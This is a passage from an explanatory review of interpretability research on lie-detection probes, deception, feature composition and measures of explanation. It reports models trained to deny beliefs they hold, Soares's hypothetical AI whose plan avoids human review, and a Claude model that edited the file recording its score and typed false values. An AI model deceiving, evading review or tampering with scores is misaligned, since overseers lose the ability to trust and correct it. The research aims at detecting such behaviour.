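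The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the threshold using scores for single tokens instead of averages for whole answers. Correcting this reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection of tests on which this kind of probe performed close to chance in many settings.

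Such results are hard to interpret because a model in a test may say something false without lying. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it might come to believe this or learn the phrase as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

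They therefore trained 13 models that state a belief in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but deny it in the answer. One believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked. On unfamiliar questions, the models trained to believe something about the user's gender acted on that belief 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with the other. This is fairly good evidence that the models had the belief, but it doesn't show that the belief was present every time they denied it.

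The table compares lies requested in a prompt with lies instilled by training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. The figures are medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
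| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROC of Apollo's probe shows that it still tends to score trained lies higher than honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary answers no longer separates the two. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the model's activations as it answers that question yes or no. Its balanced accuracy was still 0.85 on models that were only prompted to hide the user's gender, so the training itself seems to have weakened the signal. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on trained lies, but this comparison favours it because the researchers had also used the chain of thought to verify that the models held the hidden beliefs.

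Cooney and colleagues also tested prompted lies on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and found that all four methods worked better on more capable models. They think lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several. But they think we are far from being able to use one to show, for example, that a model is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. A guarantee that covers every input would require more than such a 95% result.

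A probe may also be detecting something that usually accompanies lying, rather than lying itself. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) tested eight existing probes on three models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. Many of the probes failed, particularly when both the true and false answers followed the instruction to play the character.

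To find out why, they built tests that separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In one, the model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the correct answer. The other tests separate truth from how likely an answer is and from what the character believes. Every existing probe failed at least one of the three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three. It may come closer to detecting known falsehoods, but these tests can't show whether it detects intent.

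### The missing examples of intent

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they would need to test a detector of intent. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but a dog that whines at the door so it can play in the garden may simply have learned that whining works. One could test which is true of the dog by seeing what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers could run similar experiments on a model by changing what it has reason to think the other person knows.

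Role-play makes it harder to label examples of deception. MASK, an honesty benchmark that xAI uses in its risk management framework, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it surrounded the denial with descriptions of its posture and voice, as if writing a story. It also often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompt it was given. It is unclear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone or only playing a part, like an actor who says something false on stage.

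Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked in the MASK scenarios. They conclude that Gemini may have believed it was Qwen, in which case its false statement was sincere. A researcher who assumed that its beliefs stayed the same across prompts would have labelled the statement a lie.

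Deception is hard to identify partly because people infer beliefs from actions and goals. If a hungry animal ignores a box, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. Researchers are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and in a plain conversation its only actions are more statements. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think models that use tools and take actions may provide clearer cases. The chain of thought works as evidence when current models state their intent openly, but it leaves out any deception they don't write down. The problem is also circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something already requires a kind of lie detector.

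An intent detector trained on simple lies might still work on strategic ones, but nobody can tell without reliable examples of strategic lies.

### Deception without a deception feature

Even with perfect examples, there might be no feature to find. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness*, an essay from 2023, that deception can arise from ordinary planning. He was criticising proposals to train AI systems not to have deceptive thoughts, but his argument also applies to a list of features. It seems to rest on five premises:

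1. In some situations, misleading people would help an AI achieve its goals. This is a fact about the world and not a property of any of the AI's thoughts.
2. A capable AI is good at discovering and using helpful facts in general.
3. It does this by combining general techniques, such as simplifying a problem or translating it into abstract terms. None of these is deceptive alone, but some combinations produce plans that mislead people.
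4. A detector that learned from familiar examples of deception won't recognise the abstract plans.
5. Developers can't remove the general techniques without making the AI much less useful.

In Soares's example, an AI trained against deceptive thoughts treats delays caused by human review as an abstract planning problem, and its solution happens to avoid the review. He calls the details fanciful but expects real systems to have some weakness of this kind.

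Soares says researchers could make the first premise false by building an AI with goals that deception would never serve. Safety would then depend on the AI's goals, so researchers would need good evidence about them.

The second and third premises may describe future systems better than current ones. According to Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, today's models struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out their plans, which people can monitor. They warn that this could change as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

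If an AI misled people without ever considering what they would believe, a catalogue that flagged nothing would have given them no warning. *thoughts on solving deep deception 1*, a later post on the same problem, describes deep deception this way, as misleading someone without explicitly thinking about how to do it. One could reply to the third premise that this isn't strategic deception, but that only changes the definition.

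The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed so far. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe passed tests that earlier probes failed, which suggests that better training data help. The detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested performed much worse when models had learned to lie in training than when they were prompted to lie. Neither experiment involved the abstract planning that Soares has in mind. Mark Xu of ARC asked him why an AI whose deceptive thoughts were blocked would take such an elaborate route instead of a more ordinary one. Soares agreed that the question was fair and that the idea needed more explanation.

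As for the fifth premise, researchers might leave the general techniques in place and watch how the AI combines them. Soares accepts that this could work, but only with a very deep understanding of the AI's thinking. His argument is therefore much stronger against checking labels one at a time than against complete reverse engineering. Even with complete reverse engineering, somebody would have to recognise deception among many harmless-looking steps, as in Lewis Smith's chess example. However, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda don't find that exact mechanism very plausible for language models.

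### What researchers can read so far

In the models they have tested, researchers can detect when a model represents the topic of deception and some of what it recognizes. The evidence is strongest for recognition of users' harmful intent, which a linear probe detected almost perfectly even on unfamiliar prompts. Probes can partly detect statements that the model knows are false. They catch many lies that a prompt asks for, but they often miss lies that come from training, and some of them detect disobedience or unlikely answers instead. Nobody has shown that a model's intention to mislead can be detected. Detecting that intention matters most for a claim that a model never deliberately deceives, but researchers lack reliable test cases for it.

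## Do understood parts add up to an understood whole?

Soares argues that harmless planning techniques can combine to mislead people, which is one case of a more general problem. Someone who concludes from a list of features that a model is safe assumes that if people understand every feature in the model, and each feature is harmless, then the model is harmless too. We can call this assumption the composition premise.

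Understanding each part of a system separately does not guarantee understanding the whole. Suppose an AI agent has two rules for freeing up disk space. One deletes a file's backup whenever the original exists, and the other deletes the original whenever a backup exists. Each rule alone always leaves one copy, but if both check the disk before either deletes anything, the file is lost. "Removes a spare copy" accurately describes each rule, so someone would have to consider the rules together to see the harm. Similarly, a network layer computes all its features from the same input, and none can react to the others.

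Non-linear steps are what make the effects of features hard to predict from tests of one feature at a time. If a network only multiplied by fixed weights and added, the effect of two features together would be the sum of their separate effects. Now let A and B be features that are either 0 or 1, and let a later feature be

F = ReLU(A + B − 1).

F is 1 when A and B are both present and 0 when only one of them is. Someone who tested each one alone would conclude that neither affects F.

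Elhage and colleagues' argument avoids this objection because it is about circuits, like the proof for the six-feature network. Its premise is then that people understand every feature and every way features interact. This makes the argument much more plausible, since a complete set of features and weights determines the output, but people would have far more to check.

### Counting the combinations

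A set of n features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 of them are active on a given token.

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million in the dictionary | 5.8 × 10¹⁴ | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| 300 active on one token | 44,850 | 4.5 million |

A person who checked one pair per second would need about 12 hours for the token and 18 million years for the dictionary. Many of the dictionary's pairs probably never interact, and about two-thirds of its entries are dead. But attention also combines features from different tokens, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 300 active features each has about 45 billion pairs of activations.

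Sparsity helps much more with common inputs than with new ones, because common inputs keep producing the same combinations of features, and researchers can study those and ignore the rest. Suppose two features are each active on one token in a million, independently of each other. In 40 billion tokens, the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4's dictionary, each would be active about 40,000 times, which is plenty for a good label. But they would be active together only once in a trillion tokens, so researchers would probably never see the combination, even though a user could produce it by writing one sentence that involves both subjects.

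Collecting more text doesn't solve this. Even if every token contained 4.5 million triples and no triple repeated, it would take about 1.5 quadrillion tokens to see every triple in the dictionary once.

### Weights that carry no intended meaning

Researchers could instead read the interactions from the weights, which are the same on every input. They can multiply the matrices between two features to calculate how strongly one directly influences the other, which is called a virtual weight. But superposition affects virtual weights too.

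The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows how. Suppose the network only has to pass each feature on unchanged. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the other two, but the directions overlap, so the weights to the other two are −0.5. Six of the nine virtual weights are nonzero only because three features share two dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights and describe them as essentially noise, which makes the network's predictions worse or at least doesn't improve them.

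Olah, Turner and Conerly trained two toy networks from different random seeds, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This suggests a way to tell the two kinds of weight apart. But in a more realistic toy network, the interference weights overlapped in size with the useful ones, so discarding the small weights would have removed some of both.

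A more reliable test is to remove each virtual weight and see whether the loss rises, but the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and Olah and colleagues worry that it may eventually need billions. A billion features would have up to 10¹⁸ virtual weights between them.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model has to predict a final "E". The largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", favours the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. Someone who read the circuit starting from its largest weights would therefore begin with a connection that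 has no useful function.

Written out in full, the model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues removed the 70% with the least effect on the output, and the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats. That still leaves about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters. They conclude that identifying interference is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's circuits, and they suspect that researchers also need a better set of features.

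A safety guarantee for every possible input also has to cover rare inputs and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has designed to make a network fail. Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effect as an average over about 537 million tokens, so a weight that matters only on some very rare input would look safe to remove. Olah and colleagues think it is quite likely that alignment researchers can ignore interference weights, though they are not fully convinced. These weights do influence the output, and according to one hypothesis they help cause adversarial examples.

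### Tracing one prompt at a time

Anthropic developed attribution graphs largely to avoid interference weights. An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Only features active on that prompt can interact, so the graph leaves out weights between features that never occur together.

To build an attribution graph, researchers first replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder, as *Circuit Tracing* describes. They then calculate the influences between active features and remove those that contribute little. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features.

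One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that skips the Texas step. To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found using a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for composition on a small scale, because the researchers could predict the result of a new combination from their understanding of the parts and their connections.

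Other experiments show that a feature's role can change with its context. Claude wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green" instead, the prediction for the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. The "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in many ordinary texts, so a label based on those texts would be accurate but would miss the feature's role in planning a line of poetry.

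Attribution graphs leave out a lot. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the MLPs exactly, so researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference, and they can't interpret these nodes. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. They can show what information moved from an earlier token to a later one, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced a way to break down attention as well.

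Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in these cases, their discoveries capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter estimate is informal and depends on which prompts they chose, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's features or computation they have covered. A missing result can also be ambiguous. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied, but they don't know whether Claude wasn't planning in the rest or the transcoder missed the relevant features.

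A success rate of one in four can be very useful to someone investigating a particular behaviour. For enumerative safety, the greater limitation is that each graph explains only one prompt. Explaining the model on all prompts would require adding back the weights between features that had not yet occurred together, including the interference weights.

### The complex-systems argument

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should expect this kind of difficulty because large models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components influence one another through weak, non-linear connections. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only at a certain level of complexity. Meteorologists don't track every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists rarely explain behaviour by adding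 up what individual neurons do. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that interpretability should likewise start from higher-level patterns.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add two pieces of evidence from AI. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, the components they had identified explained the model's performance less well. Models also often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott take this as a sign that the organisation of the components matters more than any one of them. This resilience also makes tests of single components harder to interpret, because if two parts can do the same job, removing either one may have no visible effect.

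The weather comparison shows that tracking the smallest parts is impractical, but those parts may still determine the whole. The comparison also works partly because the motions of individual molecules average out. Nobody has shown that features average out in the same way, and in the earlier seven-feature network, a single feature that was almost never active determined the output.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. They say this has helped make models more honest and more resistant to attack. They also warn that simplified explanations lose the unusual cases where risks often arise, but the high-level descriptions used in representation engineering can lose those cases too. Their argument is therefore stronger against the hope of guaranteeing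 safety than in favour of a particular replacement for mechanistic research.

### Families and motifs

Olah prefers to start from small parts, but he agrees that researchers will need higher-level descriptions. Programmers don't usually think in machine instructions, though they can translate a program into them when they need to check something. The cases where a simple theory fails matter most for safety, and Olah points out that a more detailed theory can predict them. For example, the ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and explaining that exception takes a finer-grained theory.

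His main reply to the large number of features is that they may come in families. The curve detectors in an image classifier, for instance, differ mainly in the angle they respond to, and the weights between them vary regularly with that angle. In language models, researchers have found neurons for a particular token in a particular language. If a model had such features for 10,000 tokens in each of 20 languages, a rule with two variables could describe all 200,000. A guarantee would still require evidence that every feature follows the rule, but checking for exceptions is easier than interpreting 200,000 unrelated features.

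Networks also contain motifs, which are abstract patterns that recur in many circuits, and there are signs of larger structures. When designers split part of an image classifier into separate branches, similar neurons tend to end up in the same branch. A small experiment suggested that networks without these branches are organised similarly, and that researchers can recover this organisation from the weights. Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Olah expected to find similar structures in language models, but he thought superposition was hiding them.

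### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports more recent evidence of large-scale organisation. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared space whose contents are available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

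Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Apart from some rescaling, it gives every token a score

s = WJh,

where h is an activation, J is the average effect of a small change in h on the model's final layer, and W converts the final layer into scores for tokens. The average covers 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later positions in the text. A high score therefore indicates a word that the model is disposed to say at some point, even if it isn't about to say it.

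In the middle and later layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Yet the next MLP amplifies them up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active ones, Claude could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions like the one about Dallas fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression.

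Another experiment replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while Claude was reading a Spanish text. Claude said the text was in French when asked, but still continued it in Spanish. The same information can therefore exist inside and outside the workspace, and different tasks use different copies.

This kind of structure could make composition more manageable. Twenty-five active directions form only 300 pairs, compared with 44,850 for 300 features, and they seem to be involved in much of the flexible reasoning that combines ideas in new ways. The true number of ideas may be even smaller. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that several words often describe one object or scene. But a shared workspace also lets one concept influence many circuits, so even a few active concepts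 could have many consequences.

Some of those contents bear directly on safety. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file that recorded the score, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. The lens reading is more direct evidence of what the model was doing than its output alone, but a few striking cases don't show that the lens can reliably detect intent. Nanda, who contributed to the commentary and reproduced some of the results on an open model, considers the evidence for a working memory strong but expects the lens to miss some important concepts and produce many false positives.

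Even a perfect list of the workspace's contents would leave part of the composition problem unsolved. The lens might show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. Nanda similarly distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding the algorithm that computes them. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that well-practised behaviour can bypass the workspace, as Claude's Spanish writing did, and that harmful behaviour might do the same if training reinforced it enough.

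## How can one measure how much an explanation explains?

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of prompts, but they relied on their own judgement of what is satisfying. Anyone who claims that an explanation of a network is nearly complete needs a measure that other people can check.

### High scores with large gaps

The most common measure is the share of loss recovered. GPT-4's dictionary scored 98.2%, largely because the baseline is very poor. Averaging over tokens can also hide a different kind of gap.

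Suppose that setting a layer to zero raises a model's average loss by 10. A dictionary reproduces the layer perfectly except for one feature, which matters on only one token in 10,000. On those tokens the loss also rises by 10, so the model gives the right word about 1/22,000 of its former probability. But the average loss rises by only 0.001, so the dictionary recovers 99.99% of the loss. If the missing feature is the one that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, the score will still barely drop. The two dictionaries for Qwen, which had similar scores but differed on refusal, were a milder example.

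Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests explanations of how a network works. If a part of the network uses only the information specified in the explanation, replacing its activation with one from another input that contains the same information shouldn't change the result. Researchers make many such replacements at random and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

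A false explanation can still score well. In the earlier network with seven features, E contributes to F ("State something false"), and so does G when the deception feature is very active. Suppose researchers believe that only E matters, and test this by replacing G with its value on a randomly chosen input. If G is active on one input in 10,000, the replacement changes F in only about 2 runs in 10,000. The explanation then scores 99.98%, even though it fails on exactly the inputs where the network states falsehoods that nobody asked for.

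A vague explanation scores even higher. If it treats every activation as dependent on every detail of the input, it allows no replacements, so it scores 100% while explaining nothing. A useful measure therefore has to account for an explanation's size as well as its accuracy.

### Counting bits

One can measure how much an explanation explains by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the explanation plus the number needed to write down whatever it leaves unexplained. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so naming one of 16,384 (2¹⁴) dictionary entries takes 14 bits. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the lowest total. Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed in 2024 to choose among SAEs this way.

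For example, a researcher could send a colleague a billion activations, each a list of 1,000 numbers that take 8 bits apiece. Sending them directly takes 8,000 bits per activation. The researcher could instead send a dictionary once and then, for each activation, the names of the active entries, an 8-bit coefficient for each, and a correction for the reconstruction error. In this example, the correction takes 1,000 bits for either of the two ordinary dictionaries below. The third dictionary has a separate entry for every activation.

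| Entries | Active at once | Bits for names and coefficients | Bits for the correction | Dictionary's cost per activation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 40 | 880 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,880 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 896 | 1,000 | 8 | 1,904 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 38 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,038 |

The third dictionary is the best on sparsity and reconstruction error alone, but its total length shows the problem with it, which is that it just copies the data. The smallest dictionary also does slightly better on total length than one with 64 times as many entries.

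The shortest description leaves out rare features, which is a problem for enumerative safety. A new entry adds 8,000 bits to the dictionary. If it saves 100 bits each time it is active, it must be active more than 80 times in the billion activations to shorten the total description. A backdoor feature might not be active that often.

### What people can prove

One can also judge an explanation by what it helps people prove. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the largest of several integers, then wrote several formal proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain value. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares these proofs by their length and by how close the accuracy they guarantee is to the model's actual accuracy.

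Proofs range from a very short but useless one, that the accuracy is at least 0%, to a brute-force one, which runs the network on every input. Brute force gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time. For example, if each input is four integers between 1 and 64, there are about 17 million inputs.

The proofs in between use some understanding of the network. If the network always attends most to the largest integer and copies it, a proof can compare integers two at a time, with only 4,096 pairs to check. The better someone understands the network, the shorter the proof they can write for a given bound. This makes proof length a measure of understanding that doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

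However, the best available bound became looser as the proofs became shorter, and ARC thinks this problem rules out proofs for large networks. A proof has to account for every way parts of the network might affect each other, including effects unrelated to how the network solves the task. Each effect adds an error term, and the bound has to hold even if all the errors are as bad as possible at once.

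Suppose the right answer leads the runner-up by 5 points, and 100 irrelevant effects each move the lead up or down by 0.1. In the worst case, they all reduce the lead, by a total of 10 points, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel and typically shift the lead by only about 1 point in total. The lead would then vanish in about 3 cases in 10 million. The gap between the worst case and the typical case grows with the number of effects, because the worst case is proportional to that number and the typical case only to its square root.

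To prove that the effects cancel, someone would have to prove that they have no hidden pattern, and proofs of this kind are very hard. For instance, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, although mathematicians expect that it does.

ARC therefore assumes that there is no pattern until somebody points one out, and it calls the result a heuristic explanation. Researchers already reason like this informally. When they traced the weights from an early curve detector to a later one in InceptionV1, they assumed that no other neuron cancels the early detector's influence, because they had no sign of one.

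Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried the approach on the transformer from the compact proofs paper. He estimated its soft accuracy, the average probability it gives to the right answer, by roughly following one of the published proofs but approximating the error terms that the proof bounded. According to ARC, his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds did.

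However, a heuristic explanation can be wrong. If a backdoor's trigger makes all 100 effects point the same way, the estimate of 3 in 10 million does not hold for inputs with the trigger. ARC accepts that its conclusions are open to revision and hopes to make them reliable by searching thoroughly for structure.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Heuristic explanations don't have a proof length, so ARC needed another way to score them. Surprise accounting asks how surprising a network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation:

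total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts everything in the explanation that happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would be to occur by chance, given only the explanation. These terms play the same roles as proof length and tightness, but both are in bits, so one can add them.

ARC demonstrates the method on a circuit made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate does if at least one is. A NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's top and bottom halves each have seven AND or OR gates and receive the same eight inputs. A final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

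| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND is matched with an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The chance of 256 TRUEs in a row is then 1 in 2²⁵⁶, which is 256 bits of surprise.

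It takes one bit to specify that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75) bits of information, or about 0.415. Over 256 inputs, the total is 106.25 bits.

The next step is to compare the two halves. Each of the 15 gate inputs in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, counting the two inputs of the final gate as one of these pairs. In the first layer, exactly one input in each pair has a NOT, while in later layers both or neither do. Specifying these 15 observations takes 15 bits.

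They imply that counterparts in the first layer are always opposite, a correlation of −1. Matching gates of different types also have opposite outputs, while those of the same type agree half the time, as if unrelated. With gate types chosen at random, the correlation therefore halves at each of the three layers and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) is 91.17.

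Finally, someone notices that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds seven more bits to the explanation, one for each pair of gates. It also shows that the bottom half is the negation of the top half, just as "it isn't raining or it isn't cold" negates "it is raining and cold". One of the two halves must be TRUE, so the final OR is always TRUE. The explanation is now a proof, and no surprise is left.

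The total hardly changed between the second and third rows, even though the 15 observations were essential to the solution. A researcher who stopped there would have had little sign that the explanation was one step from complete. A low score for a partial explanation of a real network might be misleading in the same way.

### When is an explanation complete?

Surprise accounting can also test whether there is anything left to find. ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, also measured in bits. Choosing the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, is 10 bits of optimisation, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the total surprise is no higher than the optimisation, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and ARC calls this full understanding.

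The circuit passes. Its designer chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation and joined them with an OR. About one in 2²³ random circuits of the same shape, or one in 8 million, would fit this pattern, so the design amounts to 23 bits of optimisation, the same as the explanation.

This resembles minimum description length but measures something different. The shortest description of the circuit's 256 outputs is "always TRUE", which is much shorter than the circuit but doesn't explain why this arrangement of gates always outputs TRUE.

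Readers of ARC's post objected that the bit counts depend on an arbitrary choice. Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes one bit only if each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take four bits. One reader added that specifying which of the 15 gates is meant takes about four more bits. ARC conceded that the choice of reference class, the set of circuits the real one is compared with, was somewhat arbitrary. It called this an obstacle to making surprise accounting precise and said that the core issue was unresolved.

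The concession seems to matter more for judging whether an explanation is complete than for comparing explanations. Two people who agree on a reference class can still find out which of their explanations is better. But the test for full understanding compares two totals, and a different reference class could change whether they match. For a trained network, unlike this circuit, nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation the training applied, only that it can't exceed the number of bits the weights take up.

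### Ten parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks released in January 2026, shows how far researchers can get with these standards. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each:

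new h = ReLU(Wh + vx).

Here h is the list of neuron activations, x is the next number, and W and v contain weights. After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

The smallest network that ARC describes has two neurons and reads two numbers, so its job is to point to the smaller one. ARC's analysis led it to a version with hand-picked weights that is always right. After reading x₀ and x₁, its two neurons contain

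ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The score for the first position is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and the score for the second position is the reverse. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the neurons' values are 0 and 2. The scores are then −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

The trained network is a slightly less tidy version of this one. The difference between its two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, but the coefficients depend on which of six regions the input falls in. In four regions, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients must be equal, and training has made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

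| Observation about the weights | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of four is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| The near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The calculation is almost exact, so practically no surprise remains beyond these 40 bits. ARC says the total plausibly matches the optimisation that selected the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But ARC didn't measure the optimisation. If each weight takes up 32 bits, the upper limit on the optimisation is 320 bits, so the true amount could be far from 40.

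### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network takes three numbers as input and has four neurons and 32 parameters. It is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would have made the explanation too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several cases at once. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the smaller one. Its analysis again led to a better hand-built version, with 99.99% accuracy.

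The third model has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. Each neuron can be zero or positive after each number, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. That is too many to examine one at a time, so ARC looked for features instead.

It found that neurons 2 and 4 work together to track the largest number so far. Suppose the list begins 3, 9, 5.

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 |
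|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 |

Neuron 2 contains the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 contains the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. (Both treat negative numbers as zero.) Neurons 1, 6 and 7 use these two to calculate the largest number with one recent position left out. This helps because the largest number left after removing the maximum is the second-largest. ARC built a 22-neuron network that does this for all ten positions and is right 99% of the time.

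This is a good deal of understanding in the ordinary sense, but it is incomplete by ARC's standards. Most of the remaining 11 neurons have many more strong connections, ARC hasn't matched most of the trained neurons to those in its own design, and the small approximation errors grow as the neurons become more complicated. Above all, the explanation doesn't give a good estimate of how often the network is right.

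Two readers took up the problem in the comments. One found a formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variance in the signals to four neurons, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. But this reader could only partly explain how the weights produce that pattern and had not looked at large parts of the network.

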